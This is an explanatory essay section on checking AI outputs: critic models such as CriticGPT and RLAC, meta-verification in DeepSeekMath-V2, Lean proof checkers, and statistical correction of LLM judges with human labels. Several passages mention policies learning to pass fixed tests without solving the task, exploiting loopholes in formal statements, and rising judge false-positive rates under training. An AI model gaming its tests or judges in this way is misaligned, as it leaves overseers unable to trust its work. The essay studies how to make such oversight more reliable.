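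Contractors substantially preferred CriticGPT's critiques both to those of ordinary ChatGPT and to those written by other contractors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. It had the advantage of training on bugs inserted in the same way, but ChatGPT also caught many more than the contractors without that training. The contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task. They made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help, and although they knew Python, some lacked the specialist knowledge that a task required. The researchers don't claim that the contractors were the best available reviewers, but they were typical of the people who label ChatGPT's training data, so the result shows how much the people who label data for an RLHF reward model can miss.

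CriticGPT also reports bugs that do not exist, which can lead a person to reject correct code. The best results came from contractors working with CriticGPT, who found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A person can discard a false complaint about the median function by running the code, whereas an automated loop would pass it to the generator as an instruction to change the code.

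*RLAC* gives the job of discarding false complaints to a program. Its starting point is that an open-ended answer has to meet many requirements at once. Every claim in a biography should be true, and a function should work for every possible input. Checking each requirement is expensive for the biography and impossible for the function. But an answer that must meet all its requirements fails if it fails a single one, so it is enough to check the one it is most likely to fail. *RLAC* trains a critic to find that requirement. In symbols, the generator and the critic play the game

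max over generators, min over critics: E[R(s, a, c)]

where s is the request, a is the generator's answer, c is the requirement that the critic names, and R is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

For the median function, the critic might require that the list 1, 2, 3, 4 return 2.5. An outside validator runs the function and gets 3, so the critic's reward is 1 and the generator's is 0. If the critic had instead chosen a list of odd length, the function would have passed and the rewards would have been reversed. A complaint that the validator finds invalid also counts against the critic, so the critic gains nothing by inventing bugs. As the generator improves, old complaints stop earning a reward and the critic has to look for new weaknesses.

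The researchers tested the method on short biographies, using the program FactScore to check claims against Wikipedia. They compared it with checking every claim and with a conventional reward model. The table shows the averages for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
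| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

In writing biographies, RLAC achieved the highest accuracy with less than a fifth of the checks used by the method that verified everything. Its lead over that method was small, and its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts. The test covered only 50 people, and FactScore both supplied the rewards and measured the results, so any mistakes it makes would have raised both figures. In programming, RLAC had the highest average score of the methods compared, with 9 per cent of the training data. The paper also reports that a critic which keeps learning works better than a fixed one.

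A written proof has no validator of this kind. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model that both writes and verifies proofs. The verifier looks for faults in a proof, and a second check, called meta-verification, examines whether those faults are real. DeepSeek reports that meta-verification greatly reduced the number of invented faults. This addresses a problem that Kong and colleagues found in GPT-5.5, which often rejected an invalid proof for the wrong reason.

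The formula for the accuracy of accepted answers also applies to complaints, because a complaint can be right or wrong too. Suppose 60 per cent of the verifier's complaints are justified, and the second check accepts 90 per cent of the justified ones and 30 per cent of the others. Then 82 per cent of the accepted complaints are justified. This assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the verifier's. If both report the same nonexistent faults for the same reasons, the second check will accept far more than 30 per cent of the unjustified complaints.

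DeepSeek then used the verifier to train the generator, rewarding it for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the proofs became harder to check, the researchers used more computation for each verdict and trained the verifier on the results, without human marking. The model did well on competition mathematics. But the new labels came from language models, and more computation can't correct a mistake that the verifier makes every time. If the task has a validator like RLAC's, that validator can correct such a mistake.

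### Tests, tools and proof checkers

A check that isn't a language model can catch errors that models mention but don't penalize. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 60 scientific papers, after changing five numbers in each paper's text so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the false numbers, while only about one in ten reviews of the original papers contained such a number by chance. Yet the reviewers barely lowered their scores. Some may have repeated a false number without noticing the contradiction, but the scores were still a poor guide to whether the numbers were right. A program that recalculates the numbers from the paper's data doesn't have this weakness.

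Software tests are the most common check of this kind. A test suite's false positive rate depends on which inputs it covers. If every test of the median function uses a list of odd length, the suite will always accept the faulty version, however many tests it has, but a single test with a list of even length would reveal the fault. Training increases the danger, because a policy rewarded for passing a fixed set of tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues' programming reward, based on two easy tests, had this weakness.

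Proof checkers cover every case at once. In Lean, the most widely used language for AI proofs, a small program confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how plausible it sounds. For the question of whether a proof establishes a given formal statement, the false positive rate is therefore close to zero. With f = 0, the formula from earlier becomes

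accuracy of accepted answers = p·t / (p·t) = 100 per cent

however weak the generator is. This changes the arithmetic of best-of-N sampling. With a flawed judge, 1,000 samples give a one-in-1,000 trick a 63 per cent chance of appearing and being chosen. With a proof checker, they give a one-in-1,000 correct proof the same 63 per cent chance, and no number of failed attempts makes the checker more likely to accept a wrong one.

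In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any group of referees could read. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

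A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 per cent of them came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes the proof checker Lean among mathematicians. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in October 2026. A human reader or a language model can easily miss a wrong sign in a long argument, but Lean rejects any step that the wrong sign makes invalid.

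If the wrong sign is in the statement of the theorem, however, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, because it has no access to what the mathematician meant. It is easy to write a statement that looks reasonable but is wrong. For example, a programmer might define the median of a list as a number such that at least half the list is no greater than it and at least half is no smaller. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, the number 3 meets this definition, since three of the four elements are no greater than 3 and two are no smaller. So does every other number from 2 to 3, including the correct median, 2.5. A generator could therefore write the faulty median function together with a valid proof that it returns a median in this sense.

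Someone still has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, and confirm that the proof assumes no extra axioms. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. Mathematicians have already agreed on the statement of a famous conjecture, and many of the definitions are in a shared library, but the statement for a new piece of software may be as long as the code and as likely to contain mistakes. If a language model translates the request into a formal statement, the weakest part of the check is again a language model's interpretation of what somebody wanted. If a generator makes thousands of attempts, it may eventually find any loophole in the statement, as it may with a flaw in a reward model.

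### Correcting a judge with human labels

Essays, advice and most conversation contain no formal statement to check. A developer can still have people label a sample of answers, measure how often the judge errs, and use the result to correct the estimate of how often the generator is right. Although the correction doesn't improve any single verdict, a developer needs an accurate estimate when comparing two models or deciding whether one is ready to release.

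Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests. As before, p is the generator's accuracy, t is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong ones. The judge accepts

a = p·t + (1 − p)·f

of all answers, and solving for p gives

p = (a − f) / (t − f)

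In Lee and colleagues' main example, the judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the same rates as in the worked example for verifier gain. A generator that is right 60 per cent of the time then appears to be right 66 per cent of the time, and the formula corrects this to (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60. The judge overrates any generator less than 75 per cent accurate and underrates any that is more accurate. It also makes generators look more alike. Generators that are 60 and 80 per cent accurate get raw scores of 66 and 78, a difference of 12 points instead of 20.

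The researchers tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates as a judge, then used those rates to correct its verdicts on the rest. The raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models tested, and the correction brought the bias close to zero.

The method assumes that t and f are the same for the labelled sample as for the answers under evaluation. The share of correct answers may differ, which is an advantage over several rival corrections. The assumption can fail when the generator changes, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to accept more of a strong generator's wrong answers. Suppose t is 90 per cent and a developer measures f as 30 per cent on an old model, but the judge accepts 80 per cent of a new model's wrong answers. If the new model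 is right 60 per cent of the time, the judge accepts 86 per cent of its answers, and the "corrected" accuracy is 93 per cent. Training against the judge also raises f, so the developer needs fresh labels for the generator's latest answers.

### How many labels does a judge save?

If people have to label a sample anyway, the developer could ignore the judge and count how many of the labelled answers are right. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same number of labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena gave a more precise result than the human labels alone, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to help. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85 per cent of the time to help.

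The running example shows why. The generator is right 60 per cent of the time, people label 200 answers, and the judge can assess any number of others. The table gives the 95 per cent margin of error for three ways of using the labels.

| Use of the 200 labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Count the correct answers among them | ±6.8 points |
| Estimate t and f, then correct the judge's verdicts | ±8.4 points |
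| Combine the human count with the judge's verdicts | ±5.3 points |

The correction does worse than plain counting because small errors in the estimates of t and f grow when the formula divides by t − f. It also makes no use of the share of correct answers in the labelled sample. That is why it still works when this share differs from the one in the test. If the developer draws the labelled answers at random from the test itself, combining the two sources is better. The number of labels needed then falls to a share

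1 − ρ²

of the number needed without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Here ρ² is 0.385, so 200 labels with the judge are as informative as 325 without it.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on how much a judge can reduce the need for true labels in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025). According to Kohli's summary, if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

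A short argument shows where the half comes from in the simplest case, if "no more capable" means that the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the generator's answers. The judge makes two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The generator's mistakes are the wrong answers that the judge accepts and the wrong answers that it rejects. The accepted wrong answers appear in both totals, so if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the generator, it must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones. At most half of its rejections are then justified. For right-or-wrong verdicts,

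ρ² = [P(wrong | rejected) − P(wrong | accepted)] × [P(rejected | wrong) − P(rejected | right)]

For any judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the first bracket is at most 1/2 and the second is at most 1. So ρ² is at most 1/2, and the developer still needs at least half the labels.

The saving is often much smaller. Suppose a generator and a judge are each right 90 times in 100. If the judge accepts five of the ten wrong answers and rejects five of the 90 right ones, ρ² is 0.20, and the judge saves only a fifth of the labels. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90 times in 100, although most people would call a judge with that accuracy reliable.

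The limit matters most for the strongest models, because their errors are rare and no better judge is available. It matters less when a task is much easier to check than to do. The largest Qwen model solved 8.8 per cent of Song and colleagues' Sudoku puzzles, so the limit would not apply to a judge that was right more often than that. A judge with access to tests or other tools can also be more capable than the generator, even with the same weights.

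All these calculations treat the human labels as the truth, but people differ. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the difference. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, and a judge 64 times as large did not close the gap. A developer who wanted to know what the crowdworkers thought of the summaries would therefore learn little from error rates measured against the experts.
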